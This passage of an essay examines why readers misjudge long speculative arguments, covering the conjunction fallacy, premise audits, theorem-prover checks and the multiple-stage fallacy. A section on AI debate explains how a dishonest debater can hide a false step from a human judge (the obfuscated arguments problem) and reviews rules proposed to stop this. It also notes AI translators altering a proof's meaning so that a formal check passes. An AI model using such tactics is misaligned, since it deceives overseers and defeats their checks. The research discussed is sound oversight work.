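Critics have doubted that the Linda problem shows bad reasoning. Some suggest that people hear "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their ranking sensible. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that statisticians disagree about what probability means, and that on some views it doesn't apply to a single case such as Linda. He also argued that the errors tend to disappear when the questions are about frequencies, such as how many of a hundred women like Linda are bank tellers.

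The first of Gigerenzer's objections is fairly weak because, as Tversky and Kahneman point out, the rule about conjunctions also holds in several rival theories of uncertainty. His objection about frequencies is stronger, but asking for frequencies does not always remove the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median estimate was 13.4. Other students were asked about seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place, and their median was 4.7, although these words include all the ones ending in "ing". No student saw both questions, so none had an easy chance to notice the conflict, and readers of a single speculative argument are often in the same position.

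Researchers have reproduced the conjunction fallacy for over forty years, but how often it occurs depends heavily on the example. Costello and Watts (2017) report in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* that at least 80% of people commit it for some pairs of events and hardly anyone does for others. So the Linda problem is good evidence that the mistake is common, but a poor guide to how often readers make it with any particular argument.

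### Believable conclusions and missing branches

People are supposed to judge whether an argument is valid without considering whether they believe its conclusion. In *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard tested how well people do this, using valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. One invalid argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is obviously true, but it doesn't follow. The premises instead imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people would believe.

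Participants accepted many more arguments when they believed the conclusion, and the difference was largest for invalid arguments. Psychologists call this belief bias. Someone who already expects humanity to die out soon is likely to miss a gap in the doomsday argument, and someone who finds the idea absurd may reject a good step.

Some use of prior belief is reasonable. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues argue in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* that theories that let people reason with degrees of belief don't need the traditional contrast between logic and belief. By Adams's theorem, if a valid argument has a very improbable conclusion, its premises can't all be very probable. So a reader who is confident that the conclusion is false has good reason to look for a false premise. The mistake is to infer that the argument must be invalid, or to stop looking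 for flaws once the conclusion seems right.

People are also bad at noticing what an analysis leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs listed reasons a car might not start, such as a flat battery or a problem with the fuel, and ended with a branch for all other problems. Some participants saw the full tree, and others saw one with several major branches removed. The second group should have added all the probability of the missing branches to "all other problems", but they added only a small part of it and spread the rest over the branches they could see.

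When a tree lists the ways a disaster might happen, readers who overlook the missing ones will underestimate the disaster's probability. They will overestimate it if the tree instead lists ways people might prevent the disaster and some of those are missing.

### Errors in both directions

The experiments don't show that intuition always makes long arguments look too strong, so readers can't correct for it by marking every conclusion down. Bar-Hillel's result about disjunctions matters when a conclusion can be true in other ways, as with Ana's burst pipe. A reader who underrates disjunctions will overrate the chance that all the steps hold, but will underrate the chance that at least one of several other routes leads to the same conclusion. The first error makes the conclusion seem more probable than it is, and the second makes it seem less probable. Which error is larger depends on whether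 the conclusion has other routes.

Johnson and Halpin also report an experiment in which people were mostly too cautious. Twenty-one participants judged which of two hypotheses was right, using samples of data reported by sources of varying reliability. With reliable sources, participants gave lower odds than the data justified. As the sources got worse, participants reduced their odds too slowly, and with the least reliable sources they were overconfident.

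People also tend to misjudge single probabilities, overestimating those of unlikely events and underestimating those of likely ones. *Cognitive uncertainty* notes this pattern in many surveys of expectations about things like inflation and stock prices. When a chain's steps are nearly certain, underestimating each one can make the whole chain seem much less likely than it is. In Ana's six-step chain, lowering every step from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the product from 0.94 to 0.53. A reader who corrects for rounding up by doubting every step more may therefore end up further from the truth.

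### Does expertise protect against these errors?

Tversky and Kahneman gave the Linda problem to three groups: people with no background in statistics, people who had taken at least one statistics course, and doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability and decision theory. They also used a similar problem about Bill, an unimaginative man who might be an accountant and play jazz for a hobby. In all 12 comparisons across the three groups, people on average ranked the conjunction above its less likely part. The doctoral students knew the rule but failed to notice that it applied.

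Johnson and Hill (2017), in *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, tested whether experience with investing keeps people from neglecting the less likely possibility. In one experiment, participants read that a foreign government had a 70% chance of raising public spending and a 30% chance of cutting it, and predicted the level of the US stock market in three months. When the market was unlikely to rise either way, they predicted growth of 0.33% on average. When a rise was likely only if spending was cut, they predicted 0.37%, though their other answers implied about 1.75%. Some participants may have given the single most likely level instead of an average over both possibilities, but results were similar when participants were asked how probable a rise was. People who reported more investing experience or knowledge did no better. They were amateurs rating themselves, so the result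 is weak evidence about professional traders.

The closest tests for speculative philosophy are by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they asked professional philosophers and others to judge moral cases presented in different orders. In one pair of cases, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the first case, the person can divert the trolley towards one person, and in the second, they can push one person into its path. The order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so the effect of an arbitrary order could carry over from one judgement to the next.

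Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tested whether careful thought would help, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. They also varied whether they described a choice as lives saved or lives lost. Philosophers were still swayed as much as other academics. The delay did not reduce the effects, and the judgments of philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues were no more stable than those of other philosophers.

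These are reactions to cases, and philosophers may be much better at spotting an invalid step, which is closer to what they are trained to do. But speculative arguments often rest on reactions to cases too, so the result is a reason to distrust a premise whose main support is that experts find it obvious, especially if they all met it through the same few examples.

### From a short task to a whole book

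An experiment with two or three stages can't show how large the error becomes after twenty. If readers round up at every stage, the error will grow, as it did for Johnson and Halpin's soldiers, but nobody knows whether it grows steadily over a book. A reader may get tired and round up more, or may start to feel uneasy about how many things have to go right and round up less.

The experiments are also short. Murphy and colleagues' participants needed about 15 minutes for a whole session, while someone who writes a book about the end of humanity may spend years on it and hear from many critics. Those critics should help by supplying the rivals and missing branches that people forget, but the years of work may also do harm, because an author who has long defended a step has more to lose by doubting it. We can't tell from short experiments with strangers which effect is larger.

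Psychologists can measure these errors only because they choose the probabilities and so know the right answer, which nobody knows for the doomsday argument. The experiments are good evidence that careful people make particular mistakes when they combine claims. A reader can use them to decide what to check, such as an explanation that the author called unlikely in chapter two and never mentioned again, but not to calculate how much less confident to be in the conclusion. Even the best remedy in the snail experiments required the psychologists to supply every probability, and a reader who tries it on a speculative book will have to make up most of those numbers.

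## Does writing out every premise expose errors that readers missed?

Readers who tend to treat likely steps as settled can guard against this with a premise audit, which means writing out every premise, stated or hidden, and testing each one and the inference that joins them. The work is slow, but it has exposed errors that experts missed for decades.

### An audit of a short argument

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his argument from an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Part of the argument is that guaranteeing permanent safety would require people to write the most complex software ever, with no bugs, and keep it free of bugs for a century or more, so nobody can guarantee it.

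An audit of this argument has six steps.

1. State the conclusion. Yampolskiy's is that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. That is weaker than saying that such an AI will probably cause a disaster, though a listener could easily come away with the stronger claim. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge will stand forever either.
2. List the stated premises. There is only one here, that a guarantee of safety would take software with no bugs.
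3. Add what validity needs. Koçak and colleagues supply the hidden premise that nobody has ever made complex software and kept it free of bugs indefinitely. The argument is still not valid, because people sometimes do things that nobody has done before. It needs the stronger premise that nobody ever will.
4. Fix the meaning of each term. If a misplaced button counts as a bug, then all complex software probably has bugs. But a misplaced button endangers nobody, so safety requires only the absence of dangerous bugs. The record of ordinary software is much weaker evidence that this is impossible.
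5. Look for inconsistency and redundancy. These premises can all be true together. Yampolskiy also compares permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine, which is physically impossible. An auditor can cross the comparison out, because it is apt only if permanent control is impossible too, and that is what Yampolskiy set out to show.
6. Ask what supports each premise. For the claim that nobody will ever rule out bugs, Yampolskiy adds that mathematical verification of software can approach certainty but never reach it. The claim that one dangerous bug would be fatal relies on another premise from the interview, that a threat to humanity's existence allows no second chance. Yann LeCun, another AI researcher, disagreed on the same podcast, saying that people could use good AI systems against any that went rogue.

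The audit shows that this part of Yampolskiy's argument depends on whether people can ever rule out dangerous bugs and whether they could recover from one. Someone who heard only the original version might not think to ask either question. The audit does not refute Yampolskiy, who gives further premises.

### How much speakers leave unsaid

Koçak and colleagues carried out the early steps of such an audit on a large scale, using nearly all of the podcast's first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026. AI language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models then separately extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third compared the results and wrote a final version. The models also sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements, and marked those the guest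 had not stated.

This produced 1,943 conclusions, most of them resting on four to seven premises. The arguments for 76% of the conclusions had at least one implicit premise.

The researchers then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity, with pessimistic ones from other guests. They used the models to look for each pair's root disagreements, the ones that don't depend on any other disagreement between the two arguments. The first column of percentages in the table covers the whole collection, and the other two cover only the pairs on existential risk.

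| Kind of premise | Premises of this kind that speakers left unstated | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 9.1 | 38.6 | 19.0 |
| Forecast | 4.9 | 10.7 | 25.7 |
| Cause | 32.3 | 28.6 | 40.1 |
| Value judgement | 42.5 | 16.6 | 11.1 |
| Definition | 39.7 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

Causal claims and forecasts made up about 39% of the premises but about two-thirds of the root disagreements. Speakers almost always stated their forecasts but left out about a third of their causal claims. So anyone auditing these arguments should probably look first for missing causal claims, although the figures don't show that the unstated claims are the ones opponents would dispute.

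Most hidden premises are harmless, so the 76% figure does not mean that three-quarters of the arguments were faulty. The models also supplied whatever premises each argument seemed to need, on the assumption that the speaker meant to be coherent. This charitable reading may make a muddled argument look better than it was.

To check the extraction, Koçak and colleagues had two doctoral students extract arguments by hand from 30 of the summaries, then review the 200 chains the models had found in the same summaries. The students accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing the models had made up. With an earlier version of the output, at least one student had been only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains.

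This is good evidence that the models can extract an argument from a summary. But models had also written the summaries, so the students were unlikely to notice anything the summaries left out. The students also reviewed only the extraction, not the search for disagreements, where the models were less consistent. On existential risk, both models found the same conflict in 74% of cases and traced it to exactly the same premises in 60%, so the percentages for root disagreements are less reliable than they look. Koçak and colleagues did not try to judge whether any of the premises were true.

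### Teaching people to map arguments

An argument map is a diagram with the conclusion at the top and the reasons for it, including unstated ones, branching out below. Drawing one involves the early steps of an audit. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether practice at drawing these maps makes people reason better.

Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton University took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers. They and 56 other first-year students took logical reasoning tests from the US law school admission exam at the start and end of the semester. The seminar students started with a score of about 16 and improved by 2.6 questions on average, while the others improved by 0.5. The gap between the two groups' gains was 0.71 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval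 from 0.37 to 1.04.

In a separate comparison, a grader scored 15 essays by seminar students and 44 by students in a philosophy lecture course, without knowing which students had taken the seminar. The seminar students structured their essays better and understood the arguments better, with an effect size of 0.87 (interval 0.26 to 1.48).

These effects are large for a single course, but the maps may not account for all of them. Cullen and colleagues could not assign students to the seminar at random, though they mainly recruited comparison students who had wanted a place and not got one. The seminar students also started with slightly lower scores, and adjusting for this reduces their advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5. They spent five and a half hours a week on problem sets and received detailed individual feedback, while the comparison students had no special training in analysing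 arguments. An equally intensive course that taught the same skills in prose might have worked as well. Other recent studies of argument mapping found only slight gains on the same kind of test.

The trial also doesn't directly test whether an audit finds errors that earlier readers missed. A student who gets better at short test questions may still not notice a flaw that every expert on a subject has missed. The best evidence on whether audits find such flaws comes from cases in which someone translated a well-known argument into a formal language and had a computer check it.

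### God in a theorem prover

A theorem prover is a program that works out what follows from premises written in a formal language. It uses only those premises, whereas a human reader may fill in a missing one without noticing.

In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote down an argument that God necessarily exists. It defines God as a being with every positive property and counts necessary existence as a positive property. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave the argument to several automated theorem provers. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) reports that one of them, LEO-II, found that Gödel's original premises could not all be true together.

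The inconsistency came from Gödel's definition of an essence. He defined a property as an essence of a thing if anything with that property would necessarily have all the thing's other properties, but he forgot to require that the thing itself have it. Nothing can have the property of being different from itself, so there is no exception to the rule that whatever has it also has every other property. It therefore counts as an essence of everything. Gödel also held that a thing exists necessarily only if each of its essences must belong to something. This essence can't belong to anything, so nothing could exist necessarily, yet Gödel's other premises imply that something could.

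Inconsistent premises imply every conclusion, including that God does not exist, so Gödel's original argument was valid but gave no reason to believe its conclusion. When the logician Dana Scott transcribed Gödel's notes, he added the missing requirement, which made the premises consistent. Philosophers mostly discussed Scott's version, which may be why none of them noticed the contradiction in the original. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) confirms the inconsistency with a different program. Benzmüller also used computer experiments to look for premises the argument didn't need, and presented the result in *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022).

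Checking for redundancy can go wrong, as the philosophers Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta found with a much older argument. Anselm, an eleventh-century monk, argued that God must exist because God is the greatest conceivable thing, and a thing that didn't exist would not be the greatest conceivable. Oppenheimer and Zalta had put this into logic in 1991 with three premises:

- There is a conceivable thing such that nothing greater is conceivable.
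- If that thing does not exist, something greater than it is conceivable.
- Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.

In their logic, a conceivable thing need not exist, so the premise that there is a greatest conceivable thing does not simply assume the conclusion. The premise about any two different things ensures that only one conceivable thing is the greatest.

*A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011) reports that a prover called PROVER9 found a proof of the argument that needed only the premise about what follows if the greatest conceivable thing does not exist.

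The proof depended on a mistranslation. PROVER9's language has no equivalent of "the thing such that", and Oppenheimer and Zalta's substitute conflated two claims, that there is such a thing and that it has some further feature. This made the proof too easy. The philosopher P. Garbacz pointed out some of the problems in 2012, and Oppenheimer and Zalta accept in *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (2017) that a faithful translation needs all three premises.

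They still hold that a different one-premise argument, which the faulty proof inspired, is valid. It is, but its premise depends on a less visible assumption, that there is a greatest conceivable thing. In their logic, nothing can be greater than "the greatest conceivable thing" unless there is such a thing, so anyone who denies that there is one must also reject the premise. Shortening an argument can therefore undo the work of an audit by hiding assumptions that the audit is supposed to expose.

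Neither case does much to settle whether God exists. The prover found a real contradiction in Gödel's notes, but adding a few symbols fixed it. Human readers also find such gaps. They found one in the simulation argument, which its author later had to patch.

### A proof of 15,000 pages

The largest audit so far was of a mathematical proof. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite sets of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Over several decades, about 100 mathematicians proved that their list of these groups is complete. The proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

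In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a complete version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that company staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. The translation exposed many errors in the published articles, mostly minor ones such as misprints, mistakes in tables and omitted conditions. Axiom counts 34 departures from the published record as more noteworthy, about one every 440 pages.

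The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Its proof was wrong but the theorem is true, according to Cook (2026) in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they took another route around the problem. The audit found errors that experts had missed for decades, but none of them overturned the conclusion.

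We can't safely expect speculative arguments to do as well, because people who argue about the end of humanity have far fewer ways to notice a false conclusion than the mathematicians had. Each mathematical result had to fit with many others and with examples the mathematicians could calculate, so a flaw in a proof was more likely to be a gap that someone could fill than a sign that the result was wrong.

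A computer check of a translation is also weaker evidence for the written argument than readers might suppose. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, note that an AI translator can change the meaning of a step so that the formal proof passes the check. Their examples include OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They show that the proof in Lean does not match the one in the accompanying text. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, recommends running some tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

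Mathematicians can often tolerate a formal proof that differs from the written one, because it still proves the theorem if the theorem is correctly stated in Lean. But someone auditing an argument about God or AI usually wants to know whether the argument people actually make is any good, so a mismatch defeats the purpose. Oppenheimer and Zalta's translation had this kind of mismatch, and it took human readers to notice it.

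### When nobody can find the flaw

An audit can't show that a premise is true. The argument about golden toasters would pass every step until the auditor asked what supports its premises. Answering that question takes evidence from outside the argument. Intelligence analysts, for example, weigh such evidence with a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. When the evidence is missing, an audit can at most show which premises the reader has to take on trust.

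A further problem with very long arguments came up in research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judges. The debaters break their answers into smaller claims, then focus on one claim and break it down further, until they reach one simple enough for the judge to decide. If a false answer always depends on a false claim, an honest debater should be able to lead the judge to that claim.

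*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests of this idea in which people took the role of the AI systems and argued over physics problems. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument whose conclusion both sides knew to be false, but in which neither side could find the false step. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They describe how a dishonest debater can build such an argument. The debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should also be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help to support the answer. The debater argues for the claim and then repeats the process. After ten such claims in support of a wrong answer, the chance that at least one is false is about 99.9% if they are independent.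 The opponent can be almost sure that the argument contains a false claim without being able to say which one.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example about factoring. Mathematicians can prove that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factors because it has none below some number X and none above X. At least one of those two claims must be false, but an opponent who knew which one would be on the way to factoring the number. If the debaters keep dividing the ranges, almost every range the judge looks at really will contain no factor.

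A judge might see through this example, since everyone knows that factoring is hard and so nobody should expect the opponent to find the error. The physics arguments were more troubling because honest debaters also needed long arguments that a single error could ruin, so their arguments looked much like dishonest ones. Less than half of one honest argument contained about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If 30 independent claims each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 74%. At 96% each, it is only 29%.

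Checking a sample of steps in a long argument and finding no errors is weak evidence that the argument is sound if one false step could make it wrong. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and a reader thinks it equally likely that exactly one is false and that none are. The reader checks ten steps at random, makes no mistakes, and finds nothing wrong. A flawed argument would pass this test with probability 0.9, so the chance that the argument is flawed falls only from 0.5 to 0.47. If the argument could only be wrong by having 30 false steps, the same ten checks would lower that chance to about 0.02. Barnes and Christiano similarly conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

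Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules that remove the advantage of hiding a flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability and does not have to find the false one. The prover must then choose a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. The process repeats on the chosen claim, and a human judges the last one.

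Suppose the prover offers 100 claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 0.99. Because the prover doesn't know which claim is false, the one it picks is probably true. The estimator is then off by only 0.01, and the prover earns almost nothing for pointing this out.

The rules let an honest prover win only if the prover knows the right answer to every smaller claim in the argument. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on whether the main claim is true. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the main claim changes from true to false is at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. For a chain in which every step is necessary, ρ is the number of steps, for the same reason that Adams's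 theorem adds up the premises' uncertainties.

If an argument is unstable, the estimator can still beat a dishonest prover on average, but an honest prover will also lose, even with a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, since the rules provide no way to distinguish correct but unstable arguments from false ones. An earlier version of their own proof had an error in the main theorem because of the way it defined stability. Three of them later found and fixed the error.

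In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a simpler set of rules with stronger guarantees, and an example that shows why stability matters. Someone claims that most of the 99 papers on a question support a certain view, and lists two-thirds of them as supporting it. If most of the 99 papers do not support the view, at least a quarter of the listed papers must be wrongly included. An opponent who checks one at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching an error, and ten checks will catch one about 94% of the time. But if the person lists only 50 papers, a single error is enough to overturn the majority, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, the opponent can win by showing that an argument is too fragile in this way.

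Li and colleagues also prove that no set of rules can do substantially better if it treats human judgements as a black box. These theorems are about idealised debaters. Experiments, including *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), have mostly used simpler kinds of debate.

Speculative philosophers can't rely on the guarantees, because nobody in a dispute about other universes knows whether each smaller claim is true. They can still ask how fragile an argument is, which ρ measures. Plantinga's six-step route to Christian doctrine has a ρ of 6, because it fails if any step does, while the majority of two-thirds has a ρ of only 4, even though it involves 99 papers.

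## Does multiplying the probabilities of the steps help or mislead?

Once an audit has produced a list of premises, a reader can give each one a probability and multiply the probabilities. This is the simplest form of probability propagation, calculating how uncertainty about the steps affects the probability of the conclusion. Nobody can check the result for a speculative argument, so it helps to start with a forecast whose outcome is known.

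### Six stages of doom

In August 2015 Nate Silver, a statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for US president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass, from the early free-for-all to the endgame at the party convention, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1/64, or about 1.6%.

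Silver raised the figure to about 5% a month later, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*. It was still only 12 or 13% in early January (Morris 2016, *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*), but Trump won the nomination.

That doesn't prove much by itself, since a forecaster who gives 2% to fifty different events should expect about one of them to happen. A better test came in March 2016, when Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's original numbers implied a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, that he would pass the other two. Prices in prediction markets, where people bet on events, implied about 0.74. The gap is large, but it isn't conclusive, because the 0.25 was an average over all the ways Trump might have got that far, and by March people knew which of them had happened.

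Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, used the case to illustrate the multiple-stage fallacy. He describes three faults that make the product too small.

### How the product comes out too small

The first fault is failing to update on the earlier stages. Suppose an observer in August 2015 thinks there is a 20% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who would pass each stage with probability 0.9, and an 80% chance that he is a weak one, who would pass each with probability 0.4. The chance that he passes any one stage is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same figure Silver used. But each stage that Trump passes is evidence that he is strong, which raises his chance of passing the next.

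| Stage | Chance of passing it after passing the earlier ones | Chance of passing every stage so far | The same chance with 0.5 at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This observer gives Trump a probability of 0.11 at the start, seven times the product of the six halves. After four stages, the observer's probability that he will pass both remaining stages is 0.72, close to the markets' estimate. The 20% and the other inputs are invented to fit the case, but they show that someone who correctly gives each stage even odds can still be wrong to multiply the halves.

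People who know the rule may still make the mistake. Yudkowsky suspects that people who imagine Trump passing four stages change their minds much less than people who have watched him do it.

In his post-mortem, Silver wrote that he should have used a starting probability of 10 to 12%. Sam Wang, who ran a rival election site at Princeton, thought the starting probability was not the larger problem. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016), Wang agrees that Silver had built no real statistical model, and adds that the data had long pointed towards Trump. So bad inputs probably caused some of the error, and better multiplication would not have fixed them.

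The second fault is ignoring other routes to the conclusion. If the conclusion can come true without some of the steps, the product of their probabilities is only a lower bound. For example, a candidate who wins a majority of delegates before the convention doesn't have to win a fight there. Suppose the chance of a majority is 0.6, and a candidate without one still has an even chance of winning at the convention. The chance of the nomination is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. Someone who treats the majority and the convention fight as two necessary steps gets 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. Yudkowsky did not think this fault mattered much in Silver's forecast, though Arbital points out that Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a convention fight.

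The third fault is giving middling probabilities to many stages. People hesitate to call a stage 97% likely, and this hesitation lowers the product more when there are more stages. The last column of this table gives the probability each stage would need, on average, for the whole to have a probability of 0.5.

| Number of stages | Product with 0.8 each | Product with 0.9 each | Needed per stage for a product of 0.5 |
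|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| 24 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.97 |

A reader who never gives a stage a probability above 0.9 can't give a 24-stage claim more than 0.08, whatever the evidence. Splitting a claim into more stages should leave its probability unchanged. If someone splits a stage with a probability of 0.8 into two equally probable parts, each part should get about 0.89. A reader who gives each part 0.8 lowers the stage's probability to 0.64 without any new evidence.

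Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this. The market price of 0.74 corresponded to roughly 0.9 for one of Trump's last two stages and 0.8 for the other, and a forecaster who gave those numbers without a market price to support them would have sounded rash. People who have learned from the Linda problem to distrust detailed stories may also find the low product more persuasive than they should. A sceptic who wants a low number will be tempted to add stages.

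### In defence of multiplying

The chain rule still holds. If the conditional probabilities are right, so is the product, however many factors it has. Several people who commented on a repost of Yudkowsky's text complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" obscures this. It could refer to breaking an event into stages or to the three faults, so a critic can use it to dismiss an estimate without showing that the estimate has any of the faults.

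Yudkowsky called a page by the programmer Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the multiple stage fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people whose bodies are frozen after death will one day be revived, by listing everything that could go wrong. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were already conditional. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business was the chance of that happening without society collapsing first. He had explained this in a footnote, which Yudkowsky may have missed.

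Kaufman also answered the other charges. He had looked for alternative routes and thought them negligible. He gave a probability of less than 0.1% to reviving a frozen body physically instead of scanning the brain and running it on a computer. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had set a probability above which he would sign up.

These replies refute the charge that Kaufman multiplied the wrong kind of probability. They don't show that he adjusted each probability enough for the success of the earlier steps, which he agrees is very hard to do. One commenter on the repost noted that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. That would also make it more likely that somebody develops the technology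 for revival. Kaufman had about 30 probabilities to adjust for links like this, so he is unlikely to have caught them all.

Another reply is that good forecasters use the method. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time and that nobody thought it inaccurate. Some of them were superforecasters, people whose forecasts had proved unusually accurate on questions that were later settled. This is one person's memory, and the forecasters' accuracy may have come from their skill rather than the method, but it is some evidence against Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way.

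Kaufman's example of the method succeeding is the conversion funnel. An online shop estimates what share of visitors will buy something by multiplying the share who get through each step, and he reports that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But the shop can measure each share on past visitors, and each share is automatically conditional on the earlier steps, because only people who finish one step reach the next. Someone who multiplies probabilities for the end of humanity has to imagine both the numbers and how each step depends on the earlier ones.

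### The mirror error

Avoiding very low probabilities can also make a claim look too probable. Suppose a bridge has a 10% chance of failing within a century, and an engineer divides this among ten independent causes of equal size. Each should get about 0.01. If the engineer is reluctant to go below 0.05 and gives each cause that number, the estimated chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 0.40. Dividing the same danger into thirty causes and giving each 0.05 raises the estimate to about 0.79, even though the bridge is no more likely to fail.

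Overlap between the causes makes this worse. If poor maintenance would produce several causes on the list, they tend to occur together, so treating them as independent counts much of the same danger more than once.

The multiple-stage fallacy and its mirror are the same mistake, because the chance that every stage succeeds is one minus the chance that at least one fails. Kaufman's list of ways for cryonics to fail is an example of both. In his first version, the many catch-all entries for "other" problems together gave a 75% chance of failure, most of which he later removed. A person who wants a disaster to look likely can therefore list either many ways it could happen or many things that must all go right to prevent it.

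Belli, Schwarz and colleagues found something similar in a survey, reported in *Decomposition Can Harm the Accuracy of Behavioural Frequency Reports*. They asked 87 people how many telephone calls they had made at work, using either one question or several that divided the calls by time or place. People already tended to report too many calls, and the divided questions increased this overreporting in every comparison. The parallel is loose because people were recalling counts rather than estimating probabilities.

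People in Bar-Hillel's marble experiments underestimated the chance that at least one of several events would happen, which seems to suggest the opposite. But they knew the probability of each draw and combined the probabilities incorrectly. People can also overestimate that chance by correctly combining wrong probabilities for the individual events. Writing out a list of the events can correct the first mistake while causing the second, so a long list may move a reader's estimate from too low to too high.

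### When splitting a question helps

Most experiments on decomposition (splitting a question into parts and combining the answers) have tested estimates of quantities. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) gave 280 people ten problems whose answers were in almanacs. Some people estimated the answer directly, and others estimated parts of it, which the researchers multiplied. The error ratio is how many times too large or too small an estimate was, so a perfect estimate has a ratio of 1.

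| Quantity (for the US unless stated) | Typical error ratio, direct | Typical error ratio, split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat produced in the world per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
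| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

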